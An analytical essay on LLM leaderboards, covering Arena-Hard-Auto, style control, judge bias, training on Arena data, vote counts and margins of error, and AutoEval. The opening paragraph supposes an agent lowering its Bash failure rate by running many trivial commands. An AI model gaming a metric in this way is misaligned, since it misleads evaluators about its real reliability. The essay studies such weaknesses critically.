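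The new definitions fix clear mistakes but also need testing. An agent could lower its failure rate by running many trivial commands that are almost certain to work. The language model that detects failures may also misjudge some commands, and it could overlook more failures with one agent's way of working than with another's. A useful check would be to give agents tasks with known correct results and see whether agents with better Bash Reliability scores complete more of them correctly.

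## Does Arena-Hard-Auto with style control follow substance better than the crowd?

Style can sway people's votes, downloads and complaints, so another remedy uses a language model as the judge instead. Arena-Hard-Auto, which Chatbot Arena's operators released in April 2024, has the judge compare a new model's answers to 500 fixed prompts with an older model's answers. Evaluating each model costs about $20.

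The judge tends to favour long answers too, so the operators correct its verdicts with the same regression they use on Arena. This stops a model from gaining just by writing more. There is much less evidence that the corrected scores follow substance better than people's votes do, because the operators have mostly checked the scores against those votes.

### How BenchBuilder picks the prompts

Arena-Hard-Auto's prompts come from BenchBuilder, a selection program that Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) describe in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. It starts with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and drops duplicates, non-English prompts and multi-turn conversations. An embedding model then turns each remaining prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and a clustering algorithm sorts the prompts into about 4,000 topics.

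Next, GPT-4-Turbo gives each prompt one point for each criterion it meets, out of the seven that also define the Hard Prompts category. BenchBuilder discards prompts with fewer than six points and topics whose prompts average fewer than five. Mathematical proofs and game development score high, while "Flirty Texting Strategies" scores low. BenchBuilder then picks 250 of the more than 500 remaining topics at random and takes two prompts from each. Rare topics therefore count as much as popular ones, whereas the Hard Prompts category weights topics by how often visitors ask about them.

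Selecting the prompts clearly affects the results. On a scale where 100% means full agreement with Arena's ranking, the selected prompts reached 84%, while two sets of 500 random Arena prompts that Li and colleagues also tested reached 58% and 66%. The judge's scores also differed more between strong and weak models on prompts with more points. As on Arena, larger gaps leave less room for style to change the order.

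### How the judge scores a model

In the original version, GPT-4-Turbo judges each model's answers against those of a baseline model, a GPT-4 version from March 2023. For each prompt, the judge first writes its own answer. It then compares the two models' answers and chooses one of five verdicts, from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other. It judges each pair again with the order reversed, so that a preference for whichever answer comes first cancels out.

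The 500 prompts thus produce 1,000 verdicts for each model. The operators fit a Bradley-Terry model to the verdicts on all models, giving decisive verdicts more weight than narrow ones. They report each model's strength as its expected win rate against the baseline, which scores 50 by definition.

A judge of this kind is very consistent. When GPT-4-Turbo judged the same GPT-3.5-Turbo model three times, the scores were 23.05, 22.93 and 22.75, according to LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, the post that launched the test. But because one model makes every judgment, a preference for tables would affect every score, whereas on Arena other votes outweigh a single visitor's preference.

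### The original figures

LMSYS compared Arena-Hard-Auto with two older tests that also use a language model as the judge: MT-Bench, a small set of questions, and AlpacaEval 2.0, which adjusts its scores for answer length. The comparison covered 20 models and used Arena's English ranking of 13 April 2024 as the reference.

| | Arena-Hard-Auto | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with Arena | 89.1% | 81.2% | 26.1% |
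| Separability | 87.4% | 83.2% | 22.6% |
| Cost per model | $25 | $10 | $10 |

Separability is the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals do not overlap. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so Arena-Hard-Auto separated 166 pairs and MT-Bench only 43. Arena itself separated 163, with more than 10,000 votes per model.

The agreement figure covers the pairs of models that Arena separates with confidence. A test scores 1 for a pair if it confidently ranks the two models in Arena's order, −1 if it confidently reverses them, and 0 if it can't separate them with confidence. MT-Bench's figure is low because its confidence intervals were too wide to support most of its ranking, even though that ranking had a 91% correlation with Arena's. In the October 2024 version of their paper, Li and colleagues give Arena-Hard-Auto a slightly higher agreement of 90.9% and a cost of $20.

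Neither figure shows that the judge ignores style. A judge that always chose the longer answer would be perfectly consistent, so it would separate most models whose answers differ in length. It would also agree with Arena to the extent that Arena's voters favour long answers. The April ranking didn't correct for that preference because it predates style control.

### Version 2.0 and its use in 2026

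Version 2.0 has 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts, and its judges are GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, according to *arena-hard-auto* on SourcePulse, a site that tracks open-source projects. The creative prompts fill a gap, because the seven criteria favour technical questions. They also make it harder to say what counts as style, because tone and rhythm are much of what the reader of a short story asked for.

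The operators seem to have stopped, or nearly stopped, working on the project. In January 2026, SourcePulse reported that the code had last changed six months earlier and that no changes had been proposed in the previous 30 days.

Other people still use the test, often in its old form. In June 2026, EvalScope, a software package for testing models, offered the original version with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and without style control. Stanford AIMS Lab's research database *Arena-Hard-Auto* holds the original judge's verdicts on 72 models. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists scores on both versions. Anyone who sees an Arena-Hard score of 80 therefore needs to know which version, judge and correction produced it.

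An old judge model also has trouble grading newer models. If it cannot solve a problem, it may pick the answer that repeats its own mistake. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 are now well behind the strongest models, so this could affect version 2.0 as well as the original.

### Style control for a judge

Li and colleagues include the same four style features in their fit as Arena does. The style coefficients describe the judge's preferences instead of the voters', and the operators have to estimate them again for each judge.

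Arena-Hard-Auto also compares every model with the same baseline, the old GPT-4, whose answers average 423 tokens. On Arena, a long-winded model sometimes faces an equally long-winded opponent. OpenAI's o1-mini averages 1,399 tokens, so its answers can rarely be as short as the baseline's. The regression has to estimate how o1-mini would do at equal length from verdicts on answers of unequal length. If the judge stops rewarding extra length beyond a certain point, the estimate will be wrong.

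Both rankings of November 2024 survive in Ecosyste.ms' *Arena-Hard-Auto*, a copy of the project's documentation. These are some of the scores:

| Model | Average tokens | Without control | With control |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 1,399 | 92.0 | 79.3 |
| o1-preview | 1,193 | 90.4 | 81.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | 691 | 85.2 | 86.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) | 567 | 79.3 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 668 | 74.9 | 64.0 |
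| Claude 3 Opus | 541 | 60.4 | 65.5 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 354 | 37.9 | 49.7 |

Without style control, o1-mini ranked first and the two Claude 3.5 models ranked third and eighth. With style control, the Claude models took the top two places and o1-mini fell to fourth. GPT-4o-mini also lost its clear lead over Claude 3 Opus, as it did when LMSYS introduced style control on Arena.

Among the top 20 models in the uncorrected table, style control reverses the order of 29 of the 189 pairs with different scores, or 15%. It reversed 14% of pairs in Arena's overall ranking of August 2024 and 12% in the hard-prompt ranking. The comparison is rough because the models differ and Arena's figures leave out tied ranks. But there is no sign here that replacing voters with a judge makes a ranking depend less on style, so any improvement has to come from the style correction.

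As on Arena, the correction may be too large. The o1 models reason before they answer, so their long answers may have contained more complete solutions.

A judge can also have biases that the four features don't capture, such as a preference for writing like its own. When LMSYS replaced GPT-4-Turbo with Claude 3 Opus as the judge, the scores of the three Claude 3 models rose by 11 to 17 points. Some unrelated models also scored higher, including Yi-34B, which gained 23.5 points, so bias toward the judge's own model family can't explain all of the increases.

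Li and colleagues found only small effects of this kind in the default judge, GPT-4-Turbo. It ranked OpenAI's models an average of 0.6 places higher than Arena's hard-prompt ranking did, and Anthropic's 0.8 places lower. When they combined its verdicts with those of Gemini 1.5 Pro, OpenAI's models ranked 0.4 places lower than in Arena's ranking and Anthropic's 0.4 places higher. Using two judges from different companies, as version 2.0 does, should therefore reduce this bias, though both may still favor neat formatting.

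### Telling a model to write more

An automatic judge makes it cheap to run the kind of experiment that style control on Arena still lacks. Li and colleagues gave three models an extra instruction, such as to explain everything with as much detail as possible or to use as much markdown as possible, and had GPT-4-Turbo judge the new answers. In each cell, the first number is the score without style control and the second is the score with it:

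| Instruction | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 / 41.7 | 78.6 / 75.5 | 23.1 / 33.2 |
| More detail | 53.5 / 39.8 | 80.0 / 71.2 | 25.6 / 28.9 |
| More markdown | 44.9 / 34.9 | 74.5 / 69.3 | 22.0 / 27.9 |
| No markdown | 37.5 / 39.9 | 61.7 / 62.5 | 18.0 / 30.4 |
| Chatty tone | 44.3 / 39.5 | 68.2 / 61.5 | 17.1 / 27.3 |

Without style control, asking for more detail raised the scores of all three models. Llama's answers grew 38% longer and its score rose nine points, which would be about 63 points on Arena's scale. With style control, the request lowered all three scores, and all 12 modified versions scored below their unmodified models. Li and colleagues conclude that nobody can game the corrected scores through length or markdown. The experiment supports this for simple instructions, but a developer who trains a model against the judge has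 many more ways to raise the model's score.

The markdown results show a problem with style control. Extra markdown barely raised Llama's score without the control, from 44.5 to 44.9. But style control lowered the score of the version with more markdown by 10 points and that of the ordinary version by only 2.8. The answers were equally long, so the difference must come from the formatting. If the instruction changed nothing but the formatting, the corrected scores should have been equal, yet they differ by 6.8 points. Gemini and GPT-3.5 show similar gaps of 6.2 and 5.3 points. Each score has a margin of error of two or three points, so chance is unlikely to explain all three gaps.

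One possible reason is that the regression applies the same penalty for markdown to every model, even where the judge didn't reward it, as might happen with an answer that has a header over every second sentence. Another possibility is that the judge did reward the markdown, but the instruction made the content worse by about the same amount. The scores alone can't distinguish the two, so someone would have to add markdown to finished answers without changing a word.

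The results of the opposite instruction, to use no markdown, are hard to interpret for a different reason. Without style control, it lowered the models' scores by 5 to 17 points, but it also made their answers 14% to 21% shorter. With control, Llama scored within two points of its ordinary version. Gemini still scored 13 points lower than its own, so either its content suffered or the control missed some of the effect of style.

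How much detail raises the score also depends on the judge. In an earlier test with GPT-3.5 Turbo, LMSYS found that asking for more detail added 6.7 points with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and 12.8 with Claude 3 Opus. A chatty tone also made the answers longer but added less than a point with either judge, so neither judge was scoring on length alone. LMSYS suggests that the detailed answers may really have been more helpful.

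### Agreement with style-controlled votes

After correcting the judge, Li and colleagues compared it with corrected votes. They applied style control to Arena's battles on hard English prompts and used the resulting order of the 20 models as the reference. They also compared the uncorrected judge with the uncorrected hard-prompt ranking:

| Judge's verdicts | Arena's votes | Agreement | Pairs in opposite order |
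|---|---|---|---|
| Without control | With control | 94.4% | 14 of 190 |
| With control | With control | 98.6% | 6 of 190 |
| Without control | Without control | 98.6% | 12 of 190 |

(The last column follows from the rank correlations in the paper.) The paper presents the second row as a sign that the corrected scores still match human preferences. That is a fair reading. Getting all but six of 190 pairs in the same order for $20 is impressive, and six reversals are clearly fewer than 14. But most of the 20 models, which range from GPT-4-Turbo down to Llama 2, are far apart in quality, so high agreement is easier to reach than it would be among the leading models.

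Agreement with voters is also a doubtful measure of substance. If voters and the judge both prefer longer answers even when the extra text is padding, that shared preference raises their agreement when there is no style control. A judge that scored only accuracy would disagree with the voters more often and look worse by this measure. In the table, the uncorrected judge matches the uncorrected votes slightly better than the corrected votes. This fits a shared preference for style, although the difference is only two pairs.

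Li and colleagues correct the judge's and the voters' rankings using the same regression with the same features, which doesn't fully solve this problem. If long answers are often better answers, the regression removes deserved credit from the same models in both rankings, which can then agree while both are wrong. Any preference that the judge and the voters share outside the four features, such as one for a confident tone, also remains in both rankings.

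Li and colleagues also ran a check that does not depend on Arena. They computed the scores that a judge would give if it always picked the longer answer, then compared them with the real judge's scores. The correlation was 0.40 without style control and 0.23 with it, so the real judge was far from rewarding length alone, even before the correction. It is harder to say what the correlation should be, since a good model's answers may be longer than a bad one's for good reasons.

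### Does the judge care about correct answers?

A better test of substance is to change the facts in an answer and see whether the judge's verdict changes. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) did this in *Style Outweighs Substance*, using Arena-Hard-Auto without style control. They produced several altered versions of a small Llama 3 model's answers. In one, they changed an important fact in each answer by hand, for example by turning "always" into "never". For the others, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the answers without changing the facts.

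| Change to every answer | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact wrong | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

These losses are relative, so a model with a score of 40 would fall to about 35 if it got a fact wrong in every answer, and to about 15 if it wrote as briefly as it could.

The comparison is less damning than it looks because the changes differ in size, with sarcasm affecting the whole answer and an error only one sentence. Extreme brevity may also remove explanations that a reader needs, even if the remaining facts are correct. To save money, Feuer and colleagues used a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, instead of the usual GPT-4-Turbo. It may have missed the errors, as Wu and Aji's crowd often seems to have done, rather than noticed them and given them little weight.

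LMSYS read through verdicts on which GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus disagreed and found that GPT-4-Turbo usually penalized mistakes that led to a wrong answer, while Claude 3 Opus sometimes overlooked small mistakes or treated them as minor. The difference was clearest in maths and coding. The 13% loss may therefore understate how much weight a stronger judge gives to accuracy.

Style control might reduce the penalty for short answers, since it adjusts for length. It would not correct for sarcasm, because none of its features measures tone. Researchers could repeat the experiment with GPT-4-Turbo and style control for about $20 per altered version. If the correction works as intended, the penalty for short answers should shrink while the penalty for errors stays the same or grows.

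Feuer and colleagues also asked judges to compare the answers on five criteria and give an overall verdict. They then correlated the scores on each criterion with the overall scores across models, averaging over four judges from OpenAI and Anthropic. The correlation was 0.999 for style, 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness.

The same judge gave all the ratings, so a favorable overall verdict on an answer may have raised its style rating. Correctness also has a high correlation. Because these correlations can't establish which rating drives the verdict, the altered answers are the stronger evidence.

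### Tests with known answers

If the judge followed substance better than the crowd, its ranking should match the results of tests with known answers more closely than the crowd's does. Feuer and colleagues compared eight leading models on two collections of such tests, LiveBench and HELM. Arena-Hard-Auto's scores correlated at 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, while Chatbot Arena's correlated at 0.65 and 0.68. The two collections correlated at 0.94 with each other.

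This is the most direct comparison between judge and crowd, and it favours the crowd. But it covers only eight models, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.3 to 0.9 for the estimate of 0.51, and from −0.1 to 0.9 for the estimate of 0.65. It also uses both rankings without style control. The comparison therefore can't settle which ranking is better, though it doesn't support the judge.

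To look more closely at substance, Feuer and colleagues combined 19 existing tests of world knowledge, instruction following and safety, with more than 152,000 questions in total. They used these to follow small Llama 3 models through training. In the last stage, the models learned from pairs of answers in which one was preferred to the other. This changed the scores as follows for three models with different earlier training:

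| Earlier training data | Arena-Hard-Auto | Knowledge | Instructions | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie | +22.8 | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 |
| Tulu | +8.1 | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| UltraChat | +4.6 | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 |

The judge's score for the Magpie model rose from 18.0 to 40.8, while the model's knowledge declined slightly. The higher score put this small model above a version of GPT-4 in the judge's ranking. Feuer and colleagues describe its answers as long, didactic and blandly polite.

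They go further and claim that judge preferences do not correlate with safety, knowledge or instruction following. The training results support this best for knowledge, which fell every time. Safety rose with the judge's score in all three cases, and the changes in instruction following were too small to distinguish from chance. A model can also become more useful without learning new facts, for instance by answering the question the user asked. But a 22.8-point improvement with such small changes elsewhere suggests that the judge's score reflected something these tests barely measure, and style is an obvious candidate.

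When Feuer and colleagues replaced the 500 hard prompts with questions from non-technical Reddit forums such as AskHistorians, the ranking hardly changed. This could mean that a good model is good at everything, or that the judge gives high scores to the same manner of writing in every field. The finding is consistent with the poor results of BenchBuilder's random prompts, since many of those were trivial, unlike the questions on AskHistorians. But it suggests that once the trivial prompts are gone, technical difficulty adds little to what the judge measures.

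### Training on Arena data

Developers can also prepare a model for the test. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) measured how much this helps in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critique of Chatbot Arena. Several of them work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

The Leaderboard Illusion reports an experiment in which three copies of a small Cohere model were trained in the same way, except that the share of training examples from Arena battles was 0%, 30% or 70%. The rest came from Cohere's own collection. All three copies answered the 500 Arena-Hard prompts, and GPT-4o compared their answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B. The copy without Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, the one with 30% won 42.7%, and the one with 70% won 49.9%. The paper's best-known number, a 112% gain, is the relative increase from 23.5% to 49.9%. In Arena points, the gain would be about 200.

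On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the scores were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that training had fitted the models to Arena instead of improving them in general. MMLU is a narrow test, though, and a model could learn to write much better answers to everyday technical questions without scoring higher on it.

LMArena correctly replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the experiment did not show a 112% gain on Chatbot Arena, because it used Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 prompts. Singh and colleagues had justified using Arena-Hard by citing its 98.6% correlation with Chatbot Arena, but that figure was calculated with style control applied to both, while their own test used plain win rates and a different judge. A correlation among existing models also may not hold for a model whose training targeted the test.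 The abstract of the NeurIPS version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* still gives the 112% gain, but as a result on Arena-Hard.

The reply defends Arena but weakens the case for Arena-Hard-Auto. If a modest amount of training can more than double a score, a high score on the benchmark may mainly reflect a developer's access to the right data. The benchmark's fixed, public prompts make this worse because anyone can train a model on them. Arena's live prompts repeat less, though 7.3% of the prompts in Singh and colleagues' data from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January.

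According to *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?* (Dominguez-Olmedo, 2025), the organisers also argue that access to Arena data is good for users because it helps developers adapt their models to what millions of people prefer. This defence is reasonable if the models learned to solve the problems people bring to Arena, but much weaker if they mainly learned the length and layout that win votes. Singh and colleagues could help determine which happened by applying style control to the verdicts they already have. If the gain nearly disappeared, the models would have learned mostly length and markdown from the Arena data. If it remained, it could still come from tone or other features that the control doesn't measure.

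## How many votes does each remedy leave, and how much precision is lost?

Arena-Hard-Auto needs no votes, and style control can use all of them. The Hard Prompts, Coding and Expert leaderboards discard much of the text arena's vote data, which makes their scores less certain. Whether that loss of precision is justified depends on how many votes remain and how much style bias the filter removes.

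In mid-2025, 37.3% of new prompts in LMArena's data counted as hard and 25.8% as coding. Arena's changelog puts expert prompts at 5.5% in November 2025. For a model with 10,000 votes, these shares would leave the following:

| Votes used | Share kept | Votes left | 95% margin in Arena points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All votes | 100% | 10,000 | ±7 |
| Hard prompts | 37.3% | 3,730 | ±11 |
| Coding prompts | 25.8% | 2,580 | ±13 |
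| Expert prompts | 5.5% | 550 | ±29 |

The shares change over time. In mid-2024, coding made up 19% of votes, according to slides by Chiang and colleagues. On 22 November 2026, Arena's Hard Prompts leaderboard had 4,463,398 votes, or 48% of the 9,241,799 on its text leaderboard. At that share, the hard-prompt margin would be 10 points instead of 11. The 48% isn't strictly comparable with LMArena's 2025 hard-prompt share, which leaves out follow-up votes in the same conversation.

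Separate arenas have to collect their own votes. In October 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* showed 54,137 votes for Gemini 2.5 Pro in the text arena but only 10,348 in WebDev Arena. Copilot Arena's ranking was 141 days old, and its top ten models had between 2,292 and 5,744 votes each.

A separate arena can still collect more coding votes than the filter leaves. Claude Sonnet 4.5, then a few weeks old, had 6,174 votes in the text arena, and about 1,600 of them would have been on coding prompts if the mid-2025 share still held. It already had 3,500 votes in WebDev Arena. The score gaps were also wider there, with 108 points between first and tenth place compared with 17 in the text arena, so it took fewer votes to tell the models apart. This was probably partly because fewer models competed in WebDev Arena.

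### Calculating the margin

The margins in the table come from the Bradley-Terry formula. If a model has probability $p$ of winning a battle, the vote adds $p(1-p)$ units of information about its strength. In an even match this is ¼, so $n$ votes give a standard error of $2/\sqrt{n}$ on the formula's own scale. Multiplying by $400/\ln 10$ converts this to Arena points, and multiplying by 1.96 gives the 95% margin:

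$$\text{margin} = 1.96 \times \frac{400}{\ln 10} \times \frac{2}{\sqrt{n}} \approx \frac{681}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Halving the margin therefore takes four times as many votes.

The formula assumes even matches against opponents whose strength is already known. Uneven matches are less informative, so a model that wins 75% of its battles has a margin of error 15% wider than in even matches, and one that wins 91% has a margin about 74% wider. Uncertainty in the opponents' scores adds further error. The formula also ignores Arena's reweighting of battles, which, according to the changelog, widened the published intervals.

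When Arena removes ties, the November leader's votes fall from 4,273 to 3,309 and its margin of error grows from 10 points to 13. But the gap between first and sixth place also grows, from 23 points to 28, so the ranking loses less precision than the wider margin of error alone would suggest.

Finally, the formula treats every vote as independent. Arena lets visitors vote as often as they like, and in mid-2025 about 30% of votes followed an earlier one in the same conversation. One conversation had 118 votes. If a model's votes came in groups of five from the same person, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the true margin would be 18% wider than the formula gives.

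Despite these simplifications, the formula comes close to the published margins. For the November leader, which had 4,273 votes, it gives 10.4 points, and Arena reports 10. For a Claude model with 9,408 hard-prompt votes in October 2025, it gives 7.0, and LMArena reported 7. It underestimates the margin for the model with 84,375 votes, giving 2.3 where Arena reports 3.

### More ties and longer waits

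Arena can place one model clearly above another only if their intervals don't overlap. For two models with 10,000 votes each in total, that requires a gap of about 14 points on all prompts, 22 on hard prompts, 27 on coding prompts and 58 on expert prompts. Small samples produce wide rank spreads. In one of Arena's smaller tables, the leader has 1,022 votes, a margin of 19 points and a rank spread of 1 to 13, compared with 1 to 3 for the leader of the full text table.

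Larger gaps between models can offset some of this loss. In LMArena's comparison of equal-sized samples, the top 30 models were spread 1.5 times as widely on expert prompts as on all prompts, and about 1.2 times as widely on hard prompts. The number of votes needed to separate two models falls with the square of the gap between them, so one expert vote helped separate models as much as about 2.3 ordinary votes, and one hard-prompt vote as much as about 1.4. But there were 18 times as many votes on all prompts as on expert prompts, and 2.7 times as many as on hard prompts, so both filters separated models less well overall.

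By November 2026, hard prompts no longer produced wider gaps between the top models. The top 15 spanned 34 points on all prompts and 31 on hard prompts, so the Hard Prompts filter discarded half the votes without making the leading models easier to tell apart.

The loss of votes matters most for new models. Reaching a margin of 10 points takes about 4,600 votes. A model needs about 12,400 votes in total to collect that many on hard prompts, and about 84,000 to collect that many on expert prompts. Only one model in November's top ten had 84,000 votes. A model that reached a 10-point margin on all prompts in one week would need 18 weeks to reach it on expert prompts, and its developer may have replaced it by then. For example, Arena added Claude Fable 5.1 to the text leaderboard on 2 September 2026, and Fable 5.2 was also on it less than 12 weeks later.

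LMArena used to list models it had tested before release once they had 2,000 votes, as it explained in its reply to *The Leaderboard Illusion*. With 2,000 votes, a model's overall score has a margin of error of 15 points, but only roughly 110 of those votes are on expert prompts, where the margin is 65 points. Since September 2025, LMArena has marked these models' scores as "preliminary" until enough votes arrive after release.

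### When is a filter worth its votes?

A score can be wrong because voters favour a model's style or because too few people have voted. A standard way to combine these errors is to add the square of the bias to the variance, which is the square of the standard error. A filter reduces the total error if the fall in squared bias exceeds the rise in variance:

$$b_{\text{all}}^2 - b_{\text{filter}}^2 > \frac{347^2}{n}\left(\frac{1}{s} - 1\right)$$

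$b$ is the style bias in Arena points before and after filtering, $n$ is the model's total number of votes, and $s$ is the share of votes the filter keeps. A single vote would give a standard error of 347 Arena points.

Suppose a model with 10,000 votes gains 15 points from style that its content does not justify. Suppose also that each filter would reduce this bias to 10 points, and that style control would reduce it to 5. These reductions are invented, but they show how the trade works:

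| Method | Remaining bias | Standard error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All votes, no correction | 15 | 3.5 | 15.4 |
| Hard prompts | 10 | 5.7 | 11.5 |
| Coding prompts | 10 | 6.8 | 12.1 |
| Expert prompts | 10 | 14.8 | 17.9 |
| All votes with style control | 5 | 3.5 | 6.1 |

(The typical total error is the square root of squared bias plus variance.)

The Hard Prompts and Coding filters help in this example, but the Expert filter makes the score worse even though it removes a third of the bias. It would begin to help once the model had about 16,600 votes, compared with about 1,600 for the Hard Prompts filter.

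The result depends heavily on how much bias the filter removes, and the August 2024 ranks gave only weak evidence that hard prompts reduce the influence of style. If the filter lowered the bias from 15 points to 14, a model would need about 7,000 votes before the filter helped at all, and at 10,000 votes the typical error would fall only from 15.4 to 15.1. The calculation also assumes that the reader wants to know how strong a model is on hard prompts. For someone interested in everyday questions, the filter adds another error.

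Style control reduces precision very little when there are many votes. With style control, a model with 15,793 votes has a margin of 6 points and one with 84,375 has a margin of 3. In a table without it, models with 16,343 and 83,454 votes also have margins of 6 and 3 points, respectively.

Style control's weakness is that the regression may remove too many or too few points. In the example, it beats the Hard Prompts filter if it removes between 4 and 26 points, which is within 11 points of the right correction. But if the model's longer answers were better and deserved all the points they won, the correction itself would create a bias that more votes would not reduce. The choice between the two methods therefore depends more on whether length reflects quality than on the number of votes.

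### Style control on a small subset

Combining a filter with style control could reduce the bias further, but the subset then needs enough votes to estimate the style coefficients too. If the models are evenly matched and a style feature varies independently of the others, the 95% margin of error for its coefficient is about $3.9/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the total number of votes in the subset. If the other features explain half of the variation in length, the margin for the length coefficient grows by 41%.

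This is a small problem on Arena itself. If 5.5% of today's text votes concern expert prompts, there are about 500,000 such votes, enough to estimate the length coefficient to within about 0.01. A new arena or a panel of verified experts may have only 1,000 votes. The margin is then 0.12, or 22 points for an answer that is one unit longer. For a model whose answers average half a unit longer than its opponents', this adds 11 points of uncertainty to the ordinary margin. An error in the coefficient also shifts the scores of all long-winded models in the same direction, which can move the whole group up or down the table.

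Even a large subset can contain few battles that help correct an individual model's score for length. If a model has 550 expert votes and writes the longer answer in 90% of its battles, only 55 battles show how it does with the shorter answer. The correction then relies mainly on how voters treated length in other models' battles.

One alternative is to estimate the coefficients from all votes and apply them to the subset. This removes most of the statistical noise but assumes that voters weigh style the same way on every kind of prompt. If the length coefficient is 0.25 on all votes but 0.15 in the subset, using the general value would overcorrect by 17 points per unit of length. A separate estimate would have a smaller typical error than that once the subset had about 400 votes, or 800 if the features overlap as described above. A subset with several thousand votes should therefore usually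 have its own coefficients, while a very small one should use those estimated from all votes.

A compromise is to pull the subset's estimate towards the overall estimate, strongly when the subset has few votes and weakly when it has many. This would suit a panel of experts, whose votes are expensive and whose taste in style may differ from the crowd's.

### Votes from direct chats

Arena has collected more votes by inserting battles into direct chats. After voting, the user returns to the direct conversation (Arena, 2026). Votes from these battles have counted towards the leaderboards since 12 May 2026, and Arena said that over the following month it would also add those collected since March.

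These votes are especially useful for the filtered rankings. According to the changelog, they come from longer and harder prompts than usual, with more coding and more detailed instructions. They also include no ties. A user who can't choose between the answers can skip the vote, and Arena then leaves the battle out.

The Hard Prompts category had 1,324,542 votes in mid-October 2025 and 3.4 times as many by late November 2026. The number of listed models rose from 258 to 427, so votes per model roughly doubled, which would narrow the average margin of error by about 30%. Arena doesn't say how much of this growth came from direct chats. The share of hard prompts may already have been rising before then. One Claude model had 21,340 text votes in October 2025 and 9,408 votes on hard prompts, or 44% as many.

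The advantage of being on the left does little harm to the ranking if each model appears equally often on both sides. The other bias in these votes, an advantage for the developer whose model had already been answering, matters more because it can favour particular companies. Suppose this advantage is worth 15 points, and 40% of direct chats involve Google models but only 10% involve Anthropic models. Without a correction, Google would gain about 4.5 points on Anthropic in these battles, slightly more than the November leader's lead over second place.

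Arena's correction for the developer advantage assumes that the advantage is the same size for every company, but an earlier LMArena analysis gives reason to doubt this. In 2025, Gemini models did worse in later rounds of a conversation than in the first, but the drop was smaller when the previous winning answer came from another Gemini model. For OpenAI's models, an earlier answer from the same family sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. A single correction could therefore subtract too much from the scores of OpenAI's models and too little from those of Google's.

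Style could be one source of the developer advantage. A user who has read several answers in one company's style may find a similar answer more natural, or the model may do better when continuing from text like its own. The votes don't distinguish between these explanations.

### Predicted votes

In July 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval, another way to speed up the ranking of new models. It uses a reward model, a program trained on millions of human votes to predict which answer people will prefer. Arena takes real prompts and existing answers from its battles, has the new model answer the same prompts, and uses the reward model's predictions as votes. The ranking method is otherwise the same. A provisional score takes less than an hour, and human votes later replace the predicted ones.

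Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and tested it on more than 40 newer models. Its ranking correlated above 0.98 with the ranking from human votes. AutoEval picked the better of two models more than 90% of the time when they were over 10 points apart, and always when the gap was over 15. Below 5 points, the human votes could not separate the models either.

Arena can choose the prompts, so it could use AutoEval to produce thousands of predicted votes on expert questions. That would reduce random error but not any preference for style that the reward model had learned from the crowd. As with Arena-Hard-Auto, measuring agreement with human votes can't detect that preference.

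Predicted votes can also supplement human votes instead of replacing them. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) combines the two with a method that keeps the estimate unbiased relative to the human labels. In its experiments with GPT-4, the method improved precision by as much as adding up to 50% more human labels would have. The same gain on expert prompts would reduce the margin in the first table from 29 points to about 24, which would still leave the Expert leaderboard far less precise than the one based on all votes.

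### How few votes can change first place?

Confidence intervals describe what would probably happen with another sample of voters. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) instead asked how few votes one would have to remove to change the top of a ranking. Their method estimates how strongly each vote affects the gap between two models' scores, then deletes the most influential votes and recomputes the scores to confirm the change.

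| Ranking | Votes removed to change first place | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, expert votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

In Chatbot Arena, removing two votes moved a GPT-4-Turbo model from second place to first, above a later version of GPT-4-Turbo. Both votes were losses to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing three votes was enough to change which models made the top five.

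The result is less alarming than it sounds because two votes can reverse only a tiny lead. If a model has 10,000 votes, mostly from even matches, losing once as a 95% favourite lowers its score by about 0.07 points. A reader who looked at the confidence intervals would already have treated the two models as nearly equal. Close rankings are fragile in sport too. The same method could change the top of a ranking based on 109,892 basketball games by removing 17 of them.

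MT-Bench looks much more robust, and Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest this is probably because it uses expert voters and carefully designed questions. But it ranks only six models, with GPT-4 first and an early Claude model second. If the gap between those two was large, their order would be hard to reverse whoever voted. Replacing human voters with a language-model judge did not consistently make the rankings more robust. On Chatbot Arena, removing nine of the judge's 49,938 verdicts changed which model ranked first, and MT-Bench was less robust with a judge than with experts.

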